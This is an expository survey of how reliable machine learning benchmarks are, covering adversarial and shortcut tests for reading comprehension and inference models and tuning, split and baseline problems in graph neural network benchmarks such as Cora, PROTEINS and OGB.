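Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. To write it, they changed the question's key words, invented an answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. Online workers then corrected the grammar. One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer was John Elway. When Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," a leading model changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

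Jia and Liang's added sentences lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. The drop was this large partly because, for each question, they used whichever of up to five sentences hurt the model most. With one sentence chosen at random, the models' average was about 47, while human F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2.

Among the sixteen models, the early gains on SQuAD shrank but remained substantial when a random distracting sentence was added. The best model on the ordinary questions scored 30.7 F1 points higher than the original logistic regression on those questions, and 19.4 points higher with the added sentence. The models' ranking changed more than it did on rebuilt image tests. A model called Match-LSTM beat another by six points on the ordinary questions but lost to it by three on the altered ones.

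Inference tests have a different weakness, which is that the wording of a hypothesis can reveal its label. For MultiNLI and an older test called SNLI, workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. Many wrote false hypotheses by adding "not" or "nobody", and possible ones by adding a purpose, as in "to catch a stick". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MultiNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

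They then split each test into the items this classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"), and retested three inference models. The results for MultiNLI are below.

| Model | All items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM (2016) | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM (2017) | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN (2018) | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on clues in the hypothesis and were less successful than researchers had thought. The models' accuracy levels support this, but the trend is evidence against it. From DAM to DIIN, accuracy rose by 8.3 points on the hard items and only 2.3 on the easy ones. The gain on hard items is also larger in log-odds (0.35 against 0.20), so better use of these clues cannot explain most of the progress between these models.

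McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MultiNLI followed three shallow rules. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, they tested the smaller version of BERT and three older models on HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs they wrote so that the rules give the wrong answer on half of them.

| Rule: the premise implies... | Premise | Conclusion the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
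| any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| any complete clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

All four models were nearly perfect where the rules work, but where the rules fail their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT got 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Online workers averaged 76% on HANS and linguists 97%. The workers made errors about equally often whether or not the rules worked.

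This failure came mainly from the training data. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that fit the first rule and only 261 that break it. When they added 30,000 examples built like HANS, BERT did very well on HANS, but its MultiNLI accuracy rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. A model that confused who did what to whom therefore scored almost the same on MultiNLI as one that mostly did not. BERT still failed on some sentence types that McCoy and colleagues left out of the added examples. Jia and Liang similarly found that retraining a model on their distracting sentences raised its F1 on them from 34.8 to 70.4, but the retrained model scored only 39.2 when they moved the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the invented answers.

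### Two readings of the steep curves

On one reading, scores rose sharply from 2018 to 2020 because pretraining made models much better at handling language. The main evidence is that one model improved on eleven tasks at once.

| Task | Best without BERT | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 45.4 | 60.5 |
| RTE (inference, 2,500 training examples) | 61.7 | 70.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.0 | 83.1 |
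| SWAG (choosing what happens next) | 78.0 | 86.3 |

The eleven tasks overlap. One is adapted from SQuAD, SQuAD 2.0 contains questions from SQuAD 1.1, and three test inference. Still, judging grammar and finding an answer in a paragraph have little in common, and a flaw in one dataset cannot explain gains on both.

Controlled comparisons strengthen this case. Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version of BERT on the same text, and it scored 77.8 on SQuAD 1.1, compared with 87.9 for the version that used context from both directions. Enlarging the network from 3 layers to 24 also raised accuracy from 79.8% to 87.8% on a task with just 3,600 labelled examples. A model can learn fewer of a dataset's quirks from so few labels, so most of that gain probably came from pretraining.

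The other reading is that the tests were easy to exploit. Unlike the first, it explains how models could match people on a test and then fail after small changes that people barely notice. It also fits the results on GLUE's diagnostic set, which consists of sentence pairs that experts wrote to test the handling of features such as double negation. Wang, Singh and colleagues confirmed that classifiers shown only one sentence of each pair, the hypothesis, do no better than chance on this set. Between April 2018 and July 2019, the best GLUE score rose from 70.0 to 88.4 and passed the human baseline. On the diagnostic set, where 0 means guessing and human experts average 0.80, the best result rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which closed about a quarter of the gap to the human level.

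The two readings answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The gains across tasks and the controlled comparisons are strong evidence that models improved greatly on earlier models. The shortcut experiments mostly concern how models compare with people, and they undermine any claim that models reached human-level reading when their scores passed the human baseline. Pengcheng He and colleagues, who developed DeBERTa, deny that it had reached human-level understanding. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the broader claims to how GLUE's creators presented it, as a test of general-purpose language understanding, which helped make an average over nine English tasks a general marker of progress.

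Scores kept rising even after a loophole was closed, which suggests that exploitation doesn't explain all of the progress. SQuAD 2.0 removed the guarantee that an answer exists, and the model that had scored 85.8 on version 1.1 scored only 66.3. BERT reached 83.1 four months later, and DeBERTa eventually passed the human baseline. SuperGLUE consists of tasks chosen because BERT did badly on them, and BERT's successors passed the human baseline there too. These models trained on thousands of examples of the new question types, so they may have learned new shortcuts along with new skills. The experiments with distracting sentences and HANS would be a stricter check, but they covered no model later than BERT, so they don't show how far XLNet, T5 and DeBERTa had overcome the same weaknesses.

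## Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed: classifying papers in citation networks

Graph learning researchers relied for years on Cora and two similar citation networks, CiteSeer and PubMed. The task is to assign each paper to a subject, which researchers call node classification because each paper is a node in the network. The model receives the citations and, for each paper, a row of numbers representing its words, with one number for each term in a fixed vocabulary. Most models ignore which of two linked papers cites the other.

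| Benchmark | Papers | Links | Subjects | Terms | Training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 140 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 120 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 60 |

The small number of training labels comes from the standard split. Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2016), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings*, drew 20 labelled papers per subject at random for training and another 1,000 papers for testing. Later researchers reused this split. Training may use the words and citations of every paper, including the test papers, but only the labels of the training papers.

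Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, added 500 labelled papers for choosing a model's settings. On Cora, tuning can therefore draw on more than three times as many labels as training does.

### One step of a graph neural network

Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network or GCN, became the usual starting point for later designs. Each of its steps mixes a paper's numbers with those of its neighbours and then applies learned weights:

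H′ = ReLU(D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) H W)

H holds one row of numbers per paper, A records which papers share a link, and I adds a link from each paper to itself. D holds each paper's number of links, d, including the one to itself. W contains the learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. In effect, paper i receives the numbers of each linked paper j multiplied by 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), which keeps a heavily cited paper from having too much influence on its neighbours.

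Suppose paper A is linked to paper B, and B is linked to paper C. Counting each paper's link to itself, A and C have two links each and B has three. The network multiplies A's and C's own numbers by 1/2, B's own numbers by 1/3, and any numbers passed between B and either of the others by 1/√6, or about 0.41. The vocabulary has two terms, "neural" and "gene", with learned weights of 2 and −1, so a high score suggests that a paper is about neural networks.

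| Paper | Own words (neural, gene) | After mixing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0.91, 0.41 | 1.41 |
| B | 1, 1 | 0.74, 0.33 | 1.15 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0.41, 0.41 | 0.41 |

Paper C contains neither term, so a model that used only the paper's words would have no basis for classifying it. After one step, C has a positive score, which comes entirely from its neighbour B.

The real network computes 16 such scores for each paper. It then repeats the step with a second set of weights and turns the results into a probability for each subject. The second step also brings C information from A, which is two links away. More steps would bring in information from papers further away, but Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three steps, and found that networks with more than seven were hard to train without extra connections between the steps.

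### The series from 2016 to 2020

The scores below are accuracies on the standard split. Yang and colleagues introduced Planetoid with this split, and each Planetoid score is from the version that did best on that benchmark. The GAT, GRAND and GCNII scores are the ones their developers reported.

| Date | Model | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, scored in 2016 | Iterative classification | 75.1% | 69.1% | 73.9% |
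| March 2016 | Planetoid | 75.7% | 64.7% | 77.2% |
| September 2016 | GCN | 81.5% | 70.3% | 79.0% |
| October 2017 | GAT | 83.0% | 72.5% | 79.0% |
| May 2020 | GRAND | 85.4% | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| July 2020 | GCNII | 85.5% | 73.4% | 80.2% |

GAT, the graph attention network, learns how much weight to give each neighbour, while GCN sets the weights from the number of links each paper has. GRAND hides the words of random papers during training and trains the network to give consistent predictions whichever papers are hidden. GCNII feeds the original words back in at every layer, which lets it use dozens of layers.

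The series begins in 2016, four years after AlexNet and the first neural result in the Penn Treebank series, so it cannot show how fast graph learning progressed in the first half of the period. The task is much older than the standard split. Iterative classification, a method from 2003, first labels each paper by subject from its words, then relabels it repeatedly using its neighbours' current labels. When Kipf and Welling ran it on the standard split, it came within a point of Planetoid on Cora and beat it by more than four points on CiteSeer. Because the series starts with Planetoid, it shows a gain of 5.6 points for GCN on CiteSeer, although GCN was only 1.2 points better than a method that was already 13 years old.

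On Cora, GCN's improvement looks more solid. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points in the six months between Planetoid and GCN, but by only 4.0 points in the nearly four years between GCN and GCNII, or about one point a year. The first gain is also larger when measured by the share of errors removed (24% against 22%) or the increase in log-odds (0.35 against 0.29).

### Equal tuning and a different split

A gain of one percentage point a year on a test set of 1,000 papers means ten more papers classified correctly each year. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) asked whether differences this small reflected better designs. Researchers had tested almost every new model on the same split of the same three networks, but each model had its own training procedure. For example, GCN trained for at most 200 passes through the data and GAT for up to 100,000.

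Shchur and colleagues compared four designs: GCN, GAT, MoNet, which generalises GCN by learning its mixing rule, and GraphSAGE, which was designed to handle papers absent during training. All the models had two steps and the same limit on their number of weights. They were trained with the same procedure, and the researchers searched the same range of settings for each. Each model was then run 2,000 times, with 20 random starting points on each of 100 random splits. Each split again had 20 training labels per subject, but 30 papers per subject for choosing settings and the rest for testing.

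GCN scored 81.5% on Cora and GAT 81.8%, each plus or minus 1.3 points across runs. GAT's lead was 0.3 points under equal conditions, compared with 1.5 points in the developers' own results on the standard split. GCN led GAT by half a point on CiteSeer and trailed it by 0.9 points on PubMed. GCN, the oldest and simplest of the four designs, had the best average rank across all eight networks in the study. The average scores are a better guide to how the designs rank than to the level of accuracy in the benchmark series, because Shchur and colleagues kept only the largest connected part of each network. This excluded more than a third of the papers in CiteSeer.

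They also ran the models on the standard split and on a single new one of the same size.

| Model | Cora, standard | Cora, new | PubMed, standard | PubMed, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 69.5% |
| GAT | 82.8% | 77.9% | 77.0% | 69.5% |
| MoNet | 82.2% | 77.9% | 77.7% | 70.7% |
| GraphSAGE (max-pooling) | 77.4% | 74.5% | 76.6% | 70.3% |

The models' ranking changed between the standard split and the new one on all three benchmarks. On Cora, GAT led GCN by 0.9 points on the standard split and trailed it by 1.1 on the new one. That two-point swing equals about two years of progress at the series' pace after GCN. On CiteSeer too, GAT ranked first on the standard split and GCN ranked first on the new one. On PubMed, GCN dropped from first to joint last.

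Accuracy changed even more than the ranking did. GCN lost 2.9 points on Cora and 9.5 on PubMed only because different papers were used for training and testing. The PubMed loss is larger than the 5.5 points gained over the whole series of results from Planetoid to GRAND. PubMed has only 60 training labels, so accuracy depends heavily on which papers are labeled.

Some of the differences are still meaningful. Max-pooling GraphSAGE came last on Cora on both splits and also trailed by several points on the 100 random splits. GCN's early lead over Planetoid holds up too. In 2016, Kipf and Welling also tested GCN on ten random splits of Cora, where it averaged 80.1%, still 4.4 points above Planetoid's score on the standard split. The comparison is imperfect because they did not run Planetoid on the new splits, but a gain of five or six points is hard to attribute to a lucky split, unlike a gain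 of one or two.

The 2020 records on Cora are 4.0 points above the original GCN, more than the difference between GCN and GAT, but tuning could account for most of that gain. *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs* (Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz, 2026) reports 84.4% on Cora for a carefully tuned GCN with modern training techniques, and 83.0% for GAT. The same paper's GCN scores 80.0% on PubMed, close to the results on the standard split, which suggests that the test conditions were similar. If so, an updated version of the 2016 design recovers 2.9 of the 4.0 points. The higher scores were real, but as with the retuned LSTM in language modelling, much of the gain had been wrongly credited to new designs.

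### How much the citations add

A features-only baseline is a model that uses each paper's words but not its citations. If it scores as well as a graph neural network, the benchmark can't show whether models are getting better at using graphs. Cora doesn't appear to have this problem in the older results, where features-only models scored 57.4% (Yang and colleagues), 55.1% (Kipf and Welling) and 58.2% (Shchur and colleagues), all more than 20 points below GCN. Citations are informative even without the words. Label propagation, which spreads the training labels along the citation links and ignores the text, scored 74.4% in Shchur and colleagues' comparison.

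Katsman, Lou and Gilbert judged the benchmarks much less favourably in a 2024 study that appeared in a journal in 2026. They thoroughly tuned a features-only neural network on seven common datasets and found little benefit from the graph on five of them, though Cora was an exception. The seven were the three citation networks, two networks of researchers who write papers together (Coauthor CS and Coauthor Physics) and two networks of Amazon products that customers buy together.

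To find out why the graph added so little, they gave a features-only network and a GCN a growing share of each dataset's terms, and tuned both. With 100 terms from Amazon Computers, GCN scored above 85% and the features-only network was more than 30 points behind. With all 767, GCN had barely improved, but the features-only network was less than six points behind. The product reviews evidently contain much of the same information as the links. On Cora, the gap stayed at 15 to 20 points no matter how many terms they added beyond 600.

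The next table shows these gaps when all or nearly all of the terms are used. For comparison, it also shows GCN's lead over the better of two features-only models in Shchur and colleagues' results.

| Dataset | GCN's lead, Shchur and colleagues | GCN's lead, Katsman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 23.3 points | 15 to 20 points |
| PubMed | 7.8 points | none |
| Coauthor CS | 2.8 points | features-only model ahead |
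| Coauthor Physics | 3.9 points | none |
| Amazon Computers | 18.5 points | under 6 points |

The results for the two coauthor networks need little explanation because the lead was already small in 2018. The large disagreement over Amazon Computers most likely comes from tuning. Shchur and colleagues ran the same search for settings for every model, but they chose the settings by accuracy on Cora and CiteSeer and then used them on all eight networks. Their features-only neural network scored 44.9% on Amazon Computers, almost 20 points below logistic regression, a simpler method that used the same inputs. A gap that large almost certainly means the neural network was badly set up. Its settings switched off 80% of the values during training, which may have suited Cora's long lists of mostly absent terms better than Amazon's reviews.

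More training labels are unlikely to be the explanation here, because they would have helped GCN too. GCN scored a little above 85% in the later study, not far from the 82.6% that Shchur and colleagues measured with 20 labels per class, whereas the features-only network rose by about 35 points.

Kipf and Welling's results have the same tuning weakness. They chose GCN's settings on Cora and reused them on CiteSeer for the features-only version, which scored 46.5%. Yang and colleagues had reached 57.2% on the same split with a simple linear model.

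On PubMed, by contrast, three separate teams found features-only scores of about 70% to 71% with 20 labels per subject, so tuning alone would have to add about eight points to close the gap with graph models. Extra labels can close it more easily. In a bachelor's thesis, *Learning Curves of GNNs vs MLP vs Tikhonov*, Radoi (2026) trained both kinds of model on 5 to 1,280 labelled papers per subject. On PubMed the two ended up nearly equal, with an F1 averaged over the subjects of about 0.84. On Cora the graph model was still clearly ahead at 160 labels per subject. Radoi chose most of the settings to suit the features-only network, which could have favoured it slightly, but that would make the graph model's lead on Cora more convincing.

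The claim that models don't need PubMed's citation graph may hold when labels are plentiful but fail on the standard split, where citations partly make up for the missing labels. PubMed results measure how well models learn from 60 labeled examples at least as much as how well they use a network. Cora is a better test of graph learning because no features-only model has come close to matching graph models on it.

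For their main results, Katsman and colleagues tuned only the features-only network and took the graph models' scores from earlier papers. This favors the features-only network, the reverse of the bias in the older studies. In their experiment with growing vocabularies they tuned GCN too, and the graph still added little on most of the datasets. But a gap of just under six points on Amazon Computers would be larger than the Cora series' entire gain after GCN. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, finds strong features-only results on PubMed and both coauthor networks across a much wider set of papers.

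Even where citations matter, a model may not need to learn how to combine them. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz used fixed rules to take the average, sum, minimum or maximum of the neighbours' features one link away, two links away and so on. They gave the results to an ordinary neural network along with each paper's own words. This method matched or nearly matched the tuned graph networks on 12 of 14 benchmarks, with slightly lower scores on Cora and CiteSeer. Most of the useful information lay within two links. GCN, GAT and MoNet differ mainly in how they weight a paper's neighbours, so on benchmarks where a plain average does almost as well, even a much better weighting method could raise the score only slightly.

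## Molecular and protein graphs and the Open Graph Benchmark

Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are single networks in which a model labels the nodes. In graph classification, each example is a separate graph and the model gives the whole graph one label. The best-known collections are small. MUTAG has 188 molecules, and the model predicts whether each one causes mutations in bacteria. PROTEINS has 1,113 proteins, each labelled as an enzyme or a non-enzyme. ENZYMES has 600 enzymes, divided into six classes by the kind of reaction they speed up. In both protein collections, the nodes are sections of the protein, such as helices, and the links join sections that are neighbours in the chain or in space.

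A graph neural network for this task begins with steps much like GCN's. It then combines the results for all the nodes, for example by adding them, and uses the combined result to classify the graph. Links can matter even when two graphs have the same nodes. Butane and isobutane both have four carbon atoms and ten hydrogen atoms, so a model that only counts atoms cannot distinguish them. Butane's carbons form a chain, in which the two end carbons have one carbon neighbour each and the two middle carbons have two each. In isobutane, one carbon has three carbon neighbours and the others have one each. If a network gives each carbon a score of max(0, carbon neighbours − 2), the scores add up to 0 for butane and 1 for isobutane.

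With so few graphs, researchers often split a collection into ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine. Each part of MUTAG has 18 or 19 molecules, so classifying one more molecule correctly raises the accuracy on that part by more than five percentage points.

### The PROTEINS plateau and burst

Ott and colleagues use PROTEINS as their example of a curve of record scores that stays nearly flat and then rises sharply, a pattern they suggest might indicate a late breakthrough. Their data come from Papers With Code, which collected scores as papers reported them, so the curve is only as reliable as the testing in those papers.

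Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019), in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, checked the papers behind four well-known models. None of the four came with code for choosing the model's settings. GIN's developers had reported accuracy on the validation data, the graphs used to choose those settings, which tends to be higher than accuracy on new graphs. For two other models, DiffPool and ECC, it was unclear which kind of accuracy the papers reported. A chart of record accuracies built from such papers can therefore rise because researchers changed what they measured.

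Errica and colleagues then retested these four models and GraphSAGE on nine datasets, with the same splits and input features for every model. They searched 32 to 72 combinations of settings for each model, which took more than 47,000 training runs. They also tested baselines that use node features but ignore the edges. The baseline for PROTEINS, adapted from a 2005 paper, counts the nodes of each type in a protein and feeds the counts to a small neural network. The table gives results for three of the datasets. The third, NCI1, contains 4,110 compounds that laboratories had screened against lung cancer cells.

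| Year of publication | Model | PROTEINS | ENZYMES | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Features only | 75.8% | 65.2% | 69.8% |
| 2017 | ECC | 72.3% | 29.5% | 76.2% |
| 2017 | GraphSAGE | 73.0% | 58.2% | 76.0% |
| 2018 | DGCNN | 72.9% | 38.9% | 76.4% |
| 2018 | DiffPool | 73.7% | 59.5% | 76.9% |
| 2019 | GIN | 73.3% | 59.6% | 80.0% |

On PROTEINS, the five graph networks are within 1.4 points of one another, and none matches the features-only baseline. Accuracy varied by about 3.5 points between the ten parts of the dataset, so the baseline's lead of 2.1 points may be chance. Still, the results show no sign that three years of new designs improved on the baseline's method of counting nodes. For comparison, always answering "enzyme" scores about 60%.

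These results support the plateau in the record curve, but they cannot rule out a later breakthrough, because the study includes no model newer than GIN. A sudden rise in the record is weak evidence of a breakthrough when the test set is this small. One tenth of PROTEINS is 111 proteins, which gives a standard error of about four points at 75% accuracy. A team that tried ten random splits of that size and reported the best result would expect to score about six points above its true average. Only rerunning the newer models under equal conditions could show that they had overcome the plateau.

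When a graph network does no better than a features-only baseline, Errica and colleagues suggest that either the task doesn't require the links or the network fails to use them. They favour the second explanation for PROTEINS, ENZYMES and a third protein dataset, D&D, because structure is known to affect chemical properties. The results on NCI1 show that the networks can use structure on some datasets. Every network beat the features-only baseline there by at least six points, and GIN beat it by ten. GIN's lead of 3.1 points over the next best network on NCI1 is the clearest sign of progress in the table.

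Extra input features can also make a model look better. DiffPool's developers gave each node two extra features summarizing links, and GIN's developers gave each node one. Errica and colleagues tested each model on COLLAB, a set of research collaboration networks without node features, with and without each node's number of links as an input. Adding this number raised the features-only baseline from 55.0% to 70.2% and DGCNN from 57.4% to 71.2%. GIN scored about 76% either way, so it had evidently learned to count links.

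### Falling scores on ENZYMES

The ENZYMES series is stranger because reported scores fell. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) plotted the accuracy that papers reported over about a dozen years. ENZYMES is one of their main examples in *Position*, which argues that poor benchmarks threaten graph learning's relevance.

| Period | Method | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From 2011 | Graph kernels | about 52% |
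| First tests of graph neural networks | Various, including simple GCN designs | often above 60% |
| 2023 and 2024 | Similar GCN designs | sometimes below 30% |

A graph kernel measures how similar two graphs are by a fixed rule, such as comparing the patterns of node types around each node. A curve showing only the best result to date would not show the later fall in reported results.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues find two main causes. Older papers typically tested on each tenth of the data in turn, while newer ones often use repeated random splits, which give noisier results. That explains some of the variation but not a loss of 30 points. The more important cause seems to be poor settings. One 2024 paper stopped training after 100 passes through the data, too few for a model to finish learning from such a small collection, whereas Errica and colleagues had allowed at least 1,000. The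 low scores are therefore weak evidence about the designs, and a new method compared with such a weakly trained GCN would seem to be a large advance.

The earlier rise from 52% to 60% is also hard to interpret, because some of it may come from richer input. Following earlier papers, Errica and colleagues gave their models 18 extra measurements for each node of ENZYMES, while the standard form of the best-known kernel uses only the node types. Their features-only baseline had the same measurements and scored 65.2%, above all five graph networks, so the gain over kernels is poor evidence that graph networks learn better from links.

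### Larger datasets and harder splits

The Open Graph Benchmark (OGB) was an attempt to fix these problems. In *Open Graph Benchmark*, Hu, Fey and colleagues (2020) describe 15 datasets with fixed splits and metrics. The first of these datasets appeared in May 2020. They object to the older collections on several grounds besides size. They cite an audit of Cora in which 42% of the papers had features that leaked information about their labels and 1% were duplicates. The figures for CiteSeer were 62% and 5%.

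ogbn-arxiv is OGB's closest equivalent to Cora. It contains 169,343 computer science papers from the preprint server arXiv, and the model assigns each to one of 40 subjects. Each paper's features are 128 numbers that summarise the words in its title and abstract. Models train on papers published up to 2017, use those from 2018 to choose settings, and classify those from 2019 onward. The test set has more than 45,000 papers, compared with 1,000 for Cora, which reduces the standard error from about 1.2 points to 0.2. At launch, a features-only network scored 55.5% and GCN scored 71.7%, so the citations clearly help.

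ogbg-molhiv has 41,127 molecules, and the model predicts whether each one stops HIV from replicating. The metric is ROC-AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen active molecule a higher score than a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing scores 50%. The split keeps molecules with the same basic framework together, so the test molecules differ in structure from the training ones. A chemist searching for new drugs faces much the same problem.

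Hu and colleagues also ran the same models on random splits, the usual practice with older datasets.

| Benchmark | OGB splits by | Score on OGB's split | Score on a random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-arxiv | Publication date | 71.7% | 73.5% |
| ogbg-molhiv | Molecular framework | 77.1% | 82.7% |
| ogbn-products (Amazon products) | Sales rank | 78.5% | 88.2% |
| ogbg-ppa (protein networks) | Species | 70.4% | 92.9% |

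The last difference, more than 22 points, is larger than most gains reported in this field. A high score on a random split may therefore mean only that the test examples closely resemble the training ones. The size of the effect varies by benchmark, and it is under two points on ogbn-arxiv.

OGB also set rules for reporting results. To appear on a leaderboard, a team must generally run its model from ten different random starting points and report the average and the spread. According to OGB's *Leaderboards* page, the team must also publish its code and disclose its validation score, number of parameters, hardware, use of outside data and the settings it tried. These rules address the faults that Errica and colleagues found. However, teams compute their own test scores, so they can still tune a model against the test set. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues recommend competitions with hidden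 test sets, as ImageNet had.

They also doubt that the links matter much in OGB's molecular datasets. When they replaced the chemical bonds in ogbg-molhiv with a fixed, regular pattern of links that contains no chemical information, GIN's score fell only from 69.7% to 68.6%. A model without links scored 63.8%. This suggests that much of the benefit came from letting atoms exchange information at all, whatever the molecule's real structure. But their GIN was weak compared with Hu and colleagues' plain GIN, which had scored 75.6% on the same test, and a better network might lose more without the real bonds.

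### The leaderboards before 2021

Only eight months of OGB results fall within the period from 2012 to 2020 because the benchmark was released so late. Its leaderboard for ogbg-molhiv has 42 entries, 15 of them from 2020. Five of those 15 set a new highest score.

| Date in 2020 | Method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | GIN with an extra node linked to all atoms | 77.07% ± 1.49 |
| 16 June | DeeperGCN | 78.58% ± 1.17 |
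| 22 June | HIMP | 78.80% ± 0.82 |
| 16 September | GCN with GraphNorm | 78.83% ± 1.00 |
| 21 September | Random forest on Morgan fingerprints | 80.60% ± 0.10 |

The scores of the last three graph networks differ by a quarter of a point, much less than the spread between runs of any one of them. A conventional method, a random forest trained on Morgan fingerprints, then took the record. A Morgan fingerprint lists which small fragments occur in a molecule, and a random forest combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. The method uses molecular structure, but chemists chose in advance how to describe it. It ran on an ordinary processor, and no entry beat it until Neural FingerPrints did in March 2021. Neural FingerPrints and several later leaders combined fingerprints with neural networks.

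The random forest was less successful on ogbg-molpcba, a larger molecular benchmark with 128 prediction tasks. Its average precision, a metric suited to rare positives, was 20.5%, better only than that of a plain GCN. The best graph network of 2020 reached 29.2%. The leading graph networks had not yet caught up with an older method on ogbg-molhiv, a prominent benchmark, but that result doesn't show they were useless for chemistry.

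Better settings could also account for much of the graph networks' progress on ogbg-molhiv. DGN, the best graph network in 2020, scored 79.7%, 4.1 points more than the plain GIN that Hu and colleagues entered at launch. In January 2026 another team entered a GIN with 32,385 parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as the original, and scored 79.1%. The smaller GIN gained 3.5 of the 4.1 points with a design older than the benchmark, much as the retuned GCN did on Cora.

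Several other OGB series are even shorter because the organisers had to correct the datasets. They changed the metric for ogbg-molpcba in August 2020 and the scoring of two link prediction tasks within two months of launch. In ogbg-code, the model predicts the name of a piece of code, but the input turned out to contain that name. The replacement, ogbg-code2, has no results from before February 2021. Such corrections improve a benchmark, but scores from before and after them cannot be plotted as one series.

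The dates in benchmark lists can also be misleading. OpenCodePapers, a public list of benchmark results, dates a 76.4% score on ogbn-arxiv to 30 December 2020, but that is the date of the paper that introduced one component of the model. Another component, GIANT, comes from an October 2021 paper and uses the original text of the arXiv papers in the dataset instead of the 128 numbers supplied for each. A curve drawn from this list would show a rise of almost five points within 2020, though part of that rise came later and depended on extra information.

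### A survey of 885 papers

In the most extensive check on reported results in graph learning, presented in November 2026, Ritzert used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. The resulting leaderboard lets readers compare a baseline in one paper with the same method's earlier results in other papers.

In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method's score was significantly below a value that another paper had already reported for it. The share of individual results with this problem was 16.8%, or 24.8% when values from later papers are included in the comparison. The first figure is high partly because one such score is enough to count a paper that makes many comparisons.

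To measure how much this matters, Ritzert calculates how far the better value would move a baseline towards the best score by any method:

share of the gap closed = |paper's value − best known value| / |paper's value − record|

Suppose a paper reports 70% for GCN, another paper has reached 76% with it, and the record is 80%. The better GCN score closes 6 of the 10 points between the first score and the record, or 60% of the gap. The better score closed at least half the gap in 38.5% of cases. The share was 26.2% on citation datasets and 75.0% on a group of benchmarks designed to test long-range connections. A well-tuned GCN holds the record on Peptides-struct, one of these long-range benchmarks, although the paper that introduced the dataset reported a much worse score for GCN.

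An experiment by Bechler-Speicher and colleagues shows how an outdated baseline can create apparent progress. Researchers had often used PCQM4Mv2, a large molecular dataset from 2021, to show that graph transformers, which let every node exchange information with every other, outperform ordinary graph networks. They usually compared the transformers with an old result for GINE, a version of GIN, which had an average error of 0.1195. The best transformer that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues list had an error of 0.0832. When they retuned GINE and added some structural features, its error fell to 0.0898, closing about four fifths of the gap. The retuned network is six times larger than the old one but similar in size to the transformers.

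Researchers also continue to use datasets with known faults. Use of the older collections that include MUTAG, PROTEINS and ENZYMES has declined. But another group, which includes Texas, Cornell and Squirrel, appeared in 42.4% of the 2025 conference papers that used any of the five groups Ritzert compared. The graphs in this group often link nodes of different classes. The datasets are small, some leak test data, and neural networks that use only node features do unusually well on them. In 57.3% of the papers that report results on Cornell, no graph method in the paper beats the best features-only score known today. That score may be newer than some of the papers, so the comparison reflects on the dataset more than on the papers' authors.

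No single type of model leads the field. Ritzert counted which type holds the record on each dataset with results from at least five papers. Message-passing networks such as GCN, which pass information along a graph's links, led on 47.2% of the datasets, and graph transformers led on 39.1%. Message-passing networks did better at labelling nodes, while transformers were slightly ahead at labelling whole graphs. Older methods such as random forests remain competitive on several datasets, especially molecular ones. The shares had been stable for two years, so no design has taken over graph learning the way the transformer took over language processing.

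The survey has several limitations, most of which Ritzert acknowledges. It covers only papers on arXiv, which carries about 80% of those at three leading conferences. In a check of ten papers, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, but the system found only 63.9% of the results it should have. The missing results probably make the survey undercount weak baselines, since it can't compare a score with a better one it missed. Other problems could make it overcount them. It may combine results from different test procedures, and it does not correct for the large number of statistical comparisons. The best known value is also the highest of many reports, so a careful rerun of the same method will often fall below it.

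Matching methods by name is another source of error, because papers use "GCN" for different networks. On Roman-empire, one of the newer datasets, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues scored 44.4% with a plain GCN, while an earlier paper reported 73.7% for a network with extra layers that it also called a GCN. Some of the weak baselines in the survey may likewise be different models with the same name. The main finding is still convincing, because studies that reran the models found the same weakness on citation networks, PROTEINS and PCQM4Mv2.

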